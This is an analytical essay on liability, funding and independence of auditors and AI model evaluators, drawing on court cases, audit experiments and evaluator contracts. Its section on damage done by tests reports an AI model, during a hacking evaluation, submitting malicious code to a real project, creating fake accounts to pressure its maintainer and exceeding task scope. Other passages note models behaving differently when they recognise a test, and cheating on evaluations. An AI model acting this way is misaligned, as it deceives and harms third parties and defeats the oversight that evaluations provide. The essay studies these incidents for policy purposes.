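Publishing a report publicly may be legally safer than giving it to a few buyers. Under the *Ultramares* rule, the general public usually can't sue for negligence, and a public report has stronger free-speech protection. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal judge in New York refused to extend that protection to credit ratings that agencies had shared only with a select group of investors.

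British courts start from a similar position. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used the accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. In *The Nicholas H* (1995) an inspector had let a damaged ship continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the cargo owners could not recover from the inspector's employer. European law leaves more room for claims. After the French company PIP sold defective breast implants, the EU's top court held in 2017 that national law should determine whether patients could sue the body that had certified PIP's quality system.

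Policymakers have not settled whether AI auditors should owe the public more. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asked in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) whether auditors should be held responsible for faulty audits as "public fiduciaries" and not only as service providers to their clients. It also quoted a warning from The Future Society, a nonprofit, that putting absolute liability on auditors would wrongly assume they can audit for novel risks. That objection is strong today, but it would not apply to an auditor that skipped a well-understood test.

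### Damage done by the test itself

An evaluator can also harm people who have nothing to do with its report. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well AI agents could hack. During the tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute said the attempt caused no real-world harm.

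The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, described 122 runs of the test. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the task, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, which it described as common practice for measuring what a model can do. It had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits.

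If the code had got through and damaged someone's systems, the victim would most naturally have sued whoever ran the test for negligence. The victim would have had to show that the harm was foreseeable and that reasonable precautions would have prevented it. The institute's own report would have helped the victim do so. In it, the institute acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. Evaluators should publish such admissions so that others can avoid the same mistakes, but their lawyers may advise them not to.

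Foreseeability will be easier to prove next time. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the test in simulation for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. An evaluator that reads this and then gives a capable model open internet access can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

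An American victim might still have had to sue in Britain, because the institute is part of the British government and US law gives foreign states broad immunity. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's suit over spyware that Ethiopia had allegedly put on his computer, because not all of the wrongdoing had taken place in the United States. A private evaluator would not have this immunity.

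The victim could also have sued Anthropic, which built the model, although the institute had chosen the test conditions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed to a potential contract claim by GitHub, which hosted the software project and had confirmed that the agents broke its terms of service. The testing agreement between an evaluator and a developer could determine which of them ultimately paid, especially if one had promised to indemnify the other.

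Four break-ins by Anthropic's models show how an AI developer and its evaluator could end up blaming each other. Anthropic traced the break-ins to cybersecurity tests built by a single evaluation partner. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Lowenstein Sandler identified the partner as Irregular and mentioned a misunderstanding between the two companies. If a victim of such a break-in won damages, a small evaluator that had agreed to cover the developer's losses could owe far more than its fee.

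Criminal charges seem less likely, at least for an accident. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off could amount to recklessness under the CFAA. But the provision they cite requires intentional access without authorization, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. They also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. Morris, however, wrote his program to get into other people's computers, while the institute wanted its agents to solve a simulated challenge.

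Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company running it (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The law professor Ryan Calo also doubted that a prosecution would succeed (Tech Policy Lab, 2026, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*). Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their risk assessment before turning off any safeguard, since the record can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness.

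By late September 2026, OpenAI faced a civil suit over attacks by its runaway agents, though as a developer rather than an evaluator (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026). Hugging Face, the best-known victim, had said in the summer that it would not take legal action at that time (Asharq Al-Awsat, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, 2026).

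Stricter liability for developers could affect evaluators too. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants American courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with explosives, where whoever carries on the activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. If courts considered dangerous-capability testing part of developing advanced AI, an evaluator could be liable even after taking every reasonable precaution. Lawmakers who want outside testing to continue would need to specify who bears that risk.

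The July incident disrupted the AI Security Institute's work even though there was no lawsuit. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most evaluation work only around the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but the institute went about two months without those tests.

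### Threats, bans and subpoenas

Companies have usually put pressure on outside researchers without going to court. One of the clearest early examples comes from social media. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Facebook cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but an FTC official publicly replied that the order did not prevent good-faith research. The researchers lost access to Facebook's own advertising data without any judge ruling on whether they had done anything wrong.

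AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, used a similar extension to study which pictures Instagram promoted. It found that the app seemed to favor photos of people showing bare skin. In May 2021, Facebook, which owns Instagram, told the group that the project broke its terms and mentioned "more formal engagement" if they couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and ended the project that July. Facebook denied threatening a lawsuit. The EU's Digital Services Act has since given approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms.

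Elon Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, in July 2023, accusing it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. CCDH had scraped (automatically collected) posts from X and said in published reports that the platform tolerated hate and disinformation. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", according to Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

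X had sued for breach of its terms and other claims but not for defamation, so it was seeking money for damaging reports without having to prove them false. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, had urged the court not to let companies use contract claims this way. The ruling is encouraging for anyone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, but less so for an evaluator that has signed a detailed confidentiality agreement. X said it would appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

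A company with operations in several countries can also choose where to sue. X sued Media Matters, an American watchdog, in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article. A California judge ordered X to stop pursuing the case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The ruling allowed X to continue the case in Ireland, which does not have America's actual malice rule.

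AI companies have suspended or threatened to suspend people who probed their models. The artist Reid Southen, working with the AI critic Gary Marcus, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he opened new accounts. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning that they could lose access. One of these users was Marco Figueroa, who managed an AI bug bounty program at Mozilla. A developer has good reasons to stop people who are trying to misuse or copy its model, but it often can't tell them from researchers, so its bans can end researchers' testing too.

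Government evaluators depend on developers' cooperation too. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). About a month after the institute's incident report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing there, the first time it had bypassed the institute. There's no good evidence that this was retaliation. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had limited the model to US organizations and was working with the US government to expand access. The US had also restricted exports of the previous generation that summer.

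### OpenAI's subpoenas and an uninsurable nonprofit

A lawsuit can hurt a group that nobody has accused of anything, as OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 show. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and OpenAI used the case to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. These were mostly advocacy and policy groups, so the subpoenas are indirect evidence about evaluators.

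OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, a small watchdog, for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended a nearly identical subpoena to the policy nonprofit Encode, according to The Decoder. He said that Encode had sided with Musk in the case, that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that it was not suing Encode. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was funding its critics, but a request for every conversation with a journalist or legislator goes well beyond that. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, Futurism reported.

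Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. This is Johnston's own account, and a small nonprofit that criticizes rich companies might have had trouble finding insurance anyway. But an evaluator that lost its insurance this way would have to pay the legal costs of its next lawsuit from its own savings.

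The judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek some of this evidence said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was asking for. Johnston avoided handing over the full set of documents, at least temporarily. Musk's case went to trial on April 27, 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

### Why few lawsuits don't mean little pressure

No AI developer sued an evaluator it had hired in any of these episodes. Some such disputes could be hidden from the public, since contracts often require private arbitration and settlements are often confidential, as CrowdStrike's with NSS was.

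Developers can also drop an evaluator or withhold access, which is less risky than suing. A lawsuit would draw attention to the report and might force the developer to hand over its own test results. An evaluator that wants to keep its access also has a strong incentive to settle disagreements before publication. The most severe pressure could therefore produce no lawsuits, because evaluators would not publish anything a developer would sue over.

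The small number of suits could mean that developers mostly tolerate criticism, or that evaluators withhold it for fear of being sued. Finding out would require comparing evaluators' drafts with what they published, or asking researchers what they decided not to report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 experts, comes closer to providing this evidence. It found that many researchers don't report the flaws they discover in AI systems, and attributed this to a lack of legal protection and of any good system for passing the findings on. If the lack of a reporting system is the larger problem, better legal protection alone won't get most of those flaws reported.

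## Experiments and market data on payment, liability and auditors' findings

Outsiders usually can't compare an examiner's report with what the examiner saw, but in pollution auditing a second person can remeasure the same smokestack. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in a two-year randomized trial in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported false readings, and that a new system for hiring, paying and checking auditors stopped most of the false reporting.

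### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit under an auditee-pays model, in which the plant chooses and pays its auditor. The audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, though Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

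The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 into a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept their choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. Staff from independent engineering colleges also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced, and half took place within 10 days of the audit visit.

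In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. False reporting was clearest for dust and other particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, 59% of the plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-check readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

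Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at these plants were within the limit, while auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but some dishonest reporting remained. For chimney dust, auditors still put 39% of plants just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. Firms changed their reports depending on who had hired them and who was checking, so the improvement did not come from honest firms joining and dishonest ones staying away.

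About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. Part of this effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although the researchers had good reasons to believe those readings were real.

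The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports probably changed a plant's behavior only when it had reason to fear the regulator's response. When inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

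Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but they warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might have started colluding over a longer period.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers thought that some of the changes would do little on their own. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, a reputation for leniency still wins business. If the auditor is chosen at random but the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work, it still has to invent numbers. An auditor that is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without doing better work.

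Some weaker evidence bears on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check there, presumably because they realized someone might check those plants too.

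Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor are easier to separate in a laboratory. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had participants, most around 20 years old, play firms and auditors. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm treated its workers and surroundings responsibly, then reported the firm as good or bad. In one version, the firm chose and paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did neither.

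In one study, auditors gave a favorable report 74% of the time when firms chose and paid them, 60% when firms only paid them, and 64% when firms did neither. In a second study, the figures were 69%, 64% and 62%, and these differences could be due to chance. But when the evidence in the second study suggested that a firm was probably bad, which is when leniency does the most harm, auditors whom firms chose and paid still called it good 42% of the time, about twice as often as auditors in the other two conditions.

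Firms also picked lenient auditors when they could. When an auditor had given favorable reports more than 80% of the time, firms chose it in 65% of later rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors. Letting firms choose therefore did damage both by selecting lenient auditors and by making the chosen ones feel they owed the firm something. Auditors no firm had picked, or who felt no obligation, were not clearly more lenient than those in the other versions.

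Data from real factories are less reassuring about whether AI developers could keep paying for audits as long as someone else chose the evaluator. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying its goods paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

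Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the gap. But the payer was not randomly assigned, and there were no back-checks. Brands might have made factories pay once they had improved, in which case auditors reported fewer violations partly because there were fewer to find. The auditing company's managers told the researchers that brands did not decide on this basis, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

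The effect is also small compared with the one in Gujarat. Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member of an audit team came with 0.14 more reported violations, so about four courses made as much difference as changing who paid. Teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. Short and Toffel reviewed many studies of this kind in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and found that examiners also tend to be more lenient when they face more competition or hope to sell the client other services.

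On present evidence, who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. Payment could still be harmful, though, since laboratory experiments with a fixed fee only weakly reproduce the incentive to keep a client that might return every year.

Other experiments also support taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran laboratory markets in which they varied who could hire and fire the auditor. They knew what each auditor had seen, so they could count breaches of independence directly. Moving this power from managers to investors reduced the breaches. Investors in such a market want accurate information and can act on it, but the people whom an AI system might hurt have no obvious way to choose an evaluator together.

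A regulator could choose the auditor. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment with 81 auditors in eastern China, in which designation by a regulator made them more independent. However, the auditors were answering a survey and had no real client to lose.

### Bias that auditors don't notice

The false readings in Gujarat look deliberate, since unconscious bias would not put three-quarters of all chimneys just under the limit. Examiners can also favor a client without intending to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five difficult accounting problems that the rules did not clearly resolve. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting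 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

No money or future business depended on these answers. Imagining a different client still changed them, even though the consent form had told the auditors that the study was about independence and bias. The result is not very strong statistically, and the two groups' own estimates of the correct figures did not differ significantly.

In a second experiment, 112 people played buyers, sellers or their advisers in the sale of an imaginary company. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They could earn an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

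The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. Advisers on a flat fee were not significantly less biased than those whose pay depended on the sale price. With 56 advisers split among six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

A third experiment paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well advisers knew their clients. The bias appeared again. It seemed smaller when advisers never met their clients, but that difference could have been due to chance.

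These advisers had just argued for one side, so they were more like lawyers asked to be judges than like evaluators. Three dollars is also a weak incentive to overcome a bias. Pensamiento and Valdés looked for the same kind of self-deception in their auditors but didn't find it. Auditors the firms had chosen were no more likely to believe that the firms were good, but they reported them as good anyway.

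Both kinds of bias probably exist, and which is stronger may depend on what the examiner has to judge. An auditor who writes down a false chimney reading knows it is false, so checks and bonuses can change the report. Deciding whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a biological weapon is closer to Moore's accounting problems. An evaluator might be too generous to a developer it works with every week without realizing it. Legal protection wouldn't change that judgment, because the evaluator isn't holding anything back.

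### Auditors' warnings about failing companies

The Gujarat experiment changed auditors' fear of losing customers but not their exposure to lawsuits. Research on liability has mostly used a simpler verdict, the going-concern warning, which financial auditors add to their report when they seriously doubt that a company will survive the coming year. If a company collapses after a report without this warning, investors may sue the auditor for failing to give it.

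The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made such suits harder to bring and limited most defendants to paying their own share of the losses. According to *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006), the Act significantly reduced accounting firms' exposure to suits involving publicly traded clients. If auditors had been issuing warnings partly to protect themselves, they should have issued them less often after the Act.

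*Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) examined the last audit reports of 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. After controlling for each company's size, financial stress and defaults, it found that auditors were less likely to have issued a warning after the reform than before it. Every company in the sample failed, so each missing warning was a false pass, at least in hindsight. Auditors also missed many failures under the old law, since warnings have typically preceded only about half of bankruptcies.

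A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The American economy was booming in the late 1990s, and companies that fail in good times may do so for reasons auditors find harder to foresee. The 1995 act also wrote into law auditors' duty to report on going concerns (Journal of Accountancy, 2001). That should have encouraged more warnings, so it doesn't explain the decline.

A sample of bankrupt companies also can't show how many false alarms auditors raised about companies that survived. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) extended the work to 1,871 financially stressed companies from 1992–93, 1996–97 and 1999–2000, and again found that warnings became less common after the reform. Some of the warnings that auditors stopped giving in this larger group may have been unnecessary.

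Comparing states avoids the problem of the booming economy. In *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) compared states by how easily outsiders such as lenders can sue an auditor for negligence, and by how courts divide damages among several defendants. Such suits are harder to bring under New York's *Ultramares* rule than in more permissive states. Auditors were more likely to issue warnings about financially distressed clients from states where the auditors faced greater liability.

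States differ in many ways besides their negligence law, so Anantharaman and colleagues strengthened their case with a natural experiment based on two sudden changes in auditors' liability to outsiders. In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini studied a different kind of judgment, how much money insurers set aside for future claims. Using 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004, they also found evidence that state liability rules affect what auditors do.

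In all of these studies, auditors were more cautious when they faced more liability for false passes. More caution does not necessarily mean more accuracy, because an auditor could limit its liability by issuing a warning about every struggling company, and investors would then learn nothing from the warnings.

Another option may be to make the client bear more of the risk. Some states used to follow the "audit interference rule", which made it hard for an auditor to escape liability by blaming the client's negligence. Park's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* examined states that rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, which left clients with more legal risk relative to their auditors. The clients paid higher audit fees and later had to correct their accounts less often. The higher fees suggest that clients were buying better audits, although fewer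 corrections could also mean that auditors discovered fewer mistakes.

### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, usually for a fee from the borrower. Many people blamed their generous ratings for the 2008 financial crisis, and the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made the agencies considerably easier to punish for inaccurate ones. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014) examined whether corporate bond ratings improved as a result.

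Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) summarized a study of credit ratings from 2006 to 2012, which found that ratings became lower and less informative after the Dodd-Frank Act. Agencies gave bonds a non-investment-grade rating 20% more often and issued false warnings nearly twice as often. Stock and bond prices fell only about half as much after a downgrade as they had before the act. Investors seem to have realized that a downgrade might reflect the agency's fear of legal trouble more than the borrower's finances.

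Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with an economic model by Stephen Morris, in which an adviser who worries about looking biased avoids saying what a biased adviser would say, even when it is true. A rating agency that the public suspects of favoring borrowers can therefore protect its reputation by rating a sound company too low, which makes its ratings less informative to investors.

This result is hard to interpret because the period includes the worst financial crisis in decades, and agencies that had just embarrassed themselves would probably have become stricter even without a new law. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam also reached a different conclusion about the direction of the change. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, they measured how market prices responded to rating changes and found that ratings became more informative after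 Dodd-Frank, except for highly complex assets.

The disagreement means that Dodd-Frank can't support a general claim that liability makes examiners less accurate. But the exception for complex assets is a bad sign for AI. The threat of a lawsuit gives examiners a reason to work harder if that would make them more accurate. When nobody knows how to measure something well, the easiest response to the same threat is to write a more pessimistic report.

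### Why the art cases point the other way

The accounting studies concern suits by people who relied on a favorable report, so they are not evidence that lawsuits in general make evaluators candid. The Warhol board was sued by owners whose pictures it had rejected, and suits of that kind push an examiner toward approval.

| Legal pressure | Complaint behind the suits | What happened to verdicts |
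|---|---|---|
| 1995 US reform, which reduced auditors' liability | The auditor failed to warn investors | Fewer warnings before bankruptcies |
| State laws that increase auditors' liability | The auditor was careless and outsiders lost money | More warnings about distressed companies |
| Dodd-Frank, which increased rating agencies' liability | The rating was too generous | Lower ratings and more false warnings in one study, more informative ratings for simpler assets in another |
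| Owners' suits against art boards | The board rejected a genuine work | Nobody has a comparable measurement |

The last row matters most for AI evaluators, but it has no result because none of the studies described here measures how an examiner's findings change when the company it examines becomes more or less able to sue over an adverse verdict. The decision model set out earlier predicts that such suits discourage honest failing verdicts. The accounting evidence makes this more plausible by showing that auditors respond to legal risk, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

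The two pressures also wouldn't cancel out neatly, because an evaluator that feared both could refuse the job or hedge. The warning studies can't detect either response because they count only warnings in completed audits.

Auditors gave fewer warnings after the 1995 reform made it harder for investors to sue, which also supports the earlier caution against abolishing evaluators' liability.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

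The Gujarat trial worked because the researchers could check whether the auditors' readings were accurate. A back-checker measured the same pollutant in the same place with the same equipment, so any large difference was probably the auditor's fault. One AI evaluator could similarly rerun another's tests on the same version of a model to check a reported result, such as a safeguard failing in 14 of 50 attempts. This would catch invented results and careless arithmetic.

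A back-check wouldn't show whether either evaluator had asked the right question. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating, and two honest evaluators could get results that differ just as much. A bonus for matching the back-check would then reward evaluators for using the same method as the back-checker, including whatever that method misses. This risk was small in Gujarat because everyone agreed on how to measure sulfur dioxide.

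A better check might be to hide a known problem and see whether the evaluator reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an examiner's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the change appears in the report. For AI, that could mean giving an evaluator a copy of a model deliberately trained to misbehave in a particular way. An evaluator that didn't report the flaw would look incompetent, or worse if it had found the flaw. But developers would have to cooperate, and finding a planted flaw doesn't prove that an evaluator can find a natural one.

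Pollution audits and AI tests can also both miss how their subject normally behaves. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. Some AI models behave differently when they recognize a test, even if no one at the company arranges it. Unannounced checks help more with the plants than with the models.

The small number of AI developers is another obstacle. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, so an auditor had little reason to please a plant it might never see again. If a regulator randomly assigned four evaluators to four AI developers every year, each evaluator would have a 76% chance of getting a particular developer at least once in the next five years. It would still have some reason to stay on good terms with that developer, especially if the developer gave it free computing or might later hire its staff.

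Frequent reassignment would also have a drawback, because an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when getting to know a client is expensive. But Short and colleagues found that returning auditors reported fewer violations. A compromise might be to keep the same organization for several years but change the individuals, though nobody has tested this on AI companies.

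Having few clients might give evaluators more reason to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues think this is true of auditors in a concentrated market, since everyone is watching the same few firms, but they add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

A small industry also makes it hard to tell whether a reform has worked. If a new system reduced false passes from 29% of AI audits to 5%, an improvement about as large as Gujarat's, researchers would need roughly 37 independent audits under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten developers and one audit each per year, collecting that many audits would take more than seven years, and researchers would probably never detect an effect as small as the 8% difference in the factory data. They could learn faster by randomizing individual tests within an audit, or by running experiments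 in which professional evaluators judge the same model for different imaginary clients.

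## Money, contracts and access in AI evaluation today

Evaluators of advanced AI are funded by donations, government budgets or fees from the companies they test, but all depend on those companies for access to unreleased models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR says it sometimes tests models after release without the developer's involvement, but it produced every listed report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model in partnership with the developer.

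### Who pays the evaluators

According to METR, its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Developers give it free tokens, the units of text they bill by, and early access to their models.

The free tokens are probably the easiest of these gifts to replace. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it ran 170 tasks and allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt. One attempt at every task would have used at most about 5.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $11,000 at an assumed average price of $2 per million. Repeated attempts multiply that cost, and METR also uses free tokens for its other research. Donors could still plausibly pay for a single evaluation, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model or its raw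 chain of thought.

Apollo Research generally charges clients a fair market fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo argues that evaluators deserve proper pay, as in more established industries. This argument has some merit, because outsiders can judge a fee for a defined job more easily than a large gift of credits. But this is also the auditee-pays model, and Apollo has the same incentive as any auditor to keep its clients.

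Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) is a for-profit company that tests how well AI models can hack. In September 2025, it announced that it had raised $80 million in venture capital. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named it as an outside tester, along with METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes. Irregular's capital could help it survive the loss of a client, but its investors expect growth, and few companies build frontier models.

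The UK AI Security Institute does not depend on clients for income because taxpayers fund it, at about £66 million a year in 2025. It also has its own supply of government computing power. But it still needs developers' goodwill for early access to their models.

| Evaluator | Main income | Free computing or credits | Staff with stakes in developers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Significant free tokens from developers | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Own reports, within confidentiality terms |
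| Apollo Research | Fees from clients | OpenAI offers credits to its assessors | Cannot work on that developer's evaluation | Own reports; OpenAI reviewed the one on o1 |
| Irregular | Fees and venture capital | OpenAI offers credits to its assessors | Unclear | Own reports; OpenAI reviewed the one on GPT-5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Government computing; model access from developers | Civil service rules on declaring interests | Selected results, without sensitive details |

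Evaluators often hire from the companies they test, and these hires may own valuable shares in those companies. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who founded METR, said she sold all her OpenAI equity to limit real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she also signed a secret agreement not to disparage it. Read strictly, the agreement forbade her to criticize OpenAI for some time while she led METR, a leading evaluator that examined the company. She later understood from lawyers that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and OpenAI told former employees in 2024 that it would not enforce such terms.

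Donors can influence evaluators too. Tech Policy Press published an argument that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support a robust evaluation industry. METR bans donations from frontier developers' employees, which closes an obvious indirect route for developers to influence it, but METR can't stop a foundation from losing interest or from preferring evaluators who find something alarming.

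### Confidentiality and the developer's approval

Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements in November 2025 but called them illustrative, so a particular evaluator's terms may differ.

The confidentiality clause covers anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products or research while doing the work, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator bound by it therefore needs permission to publish its own findings or to disclose the terms that restrict publication. In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asks instead that evaluators disclose the broader terms of an evaluation and the nature of their access.

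The clause has the usual exceptions for information already public, already known to the evaluator, or properly obtained from someone else. In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in AI. METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025 and on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 11 months later, so a report delayed by two years would describe a model that few people still used.

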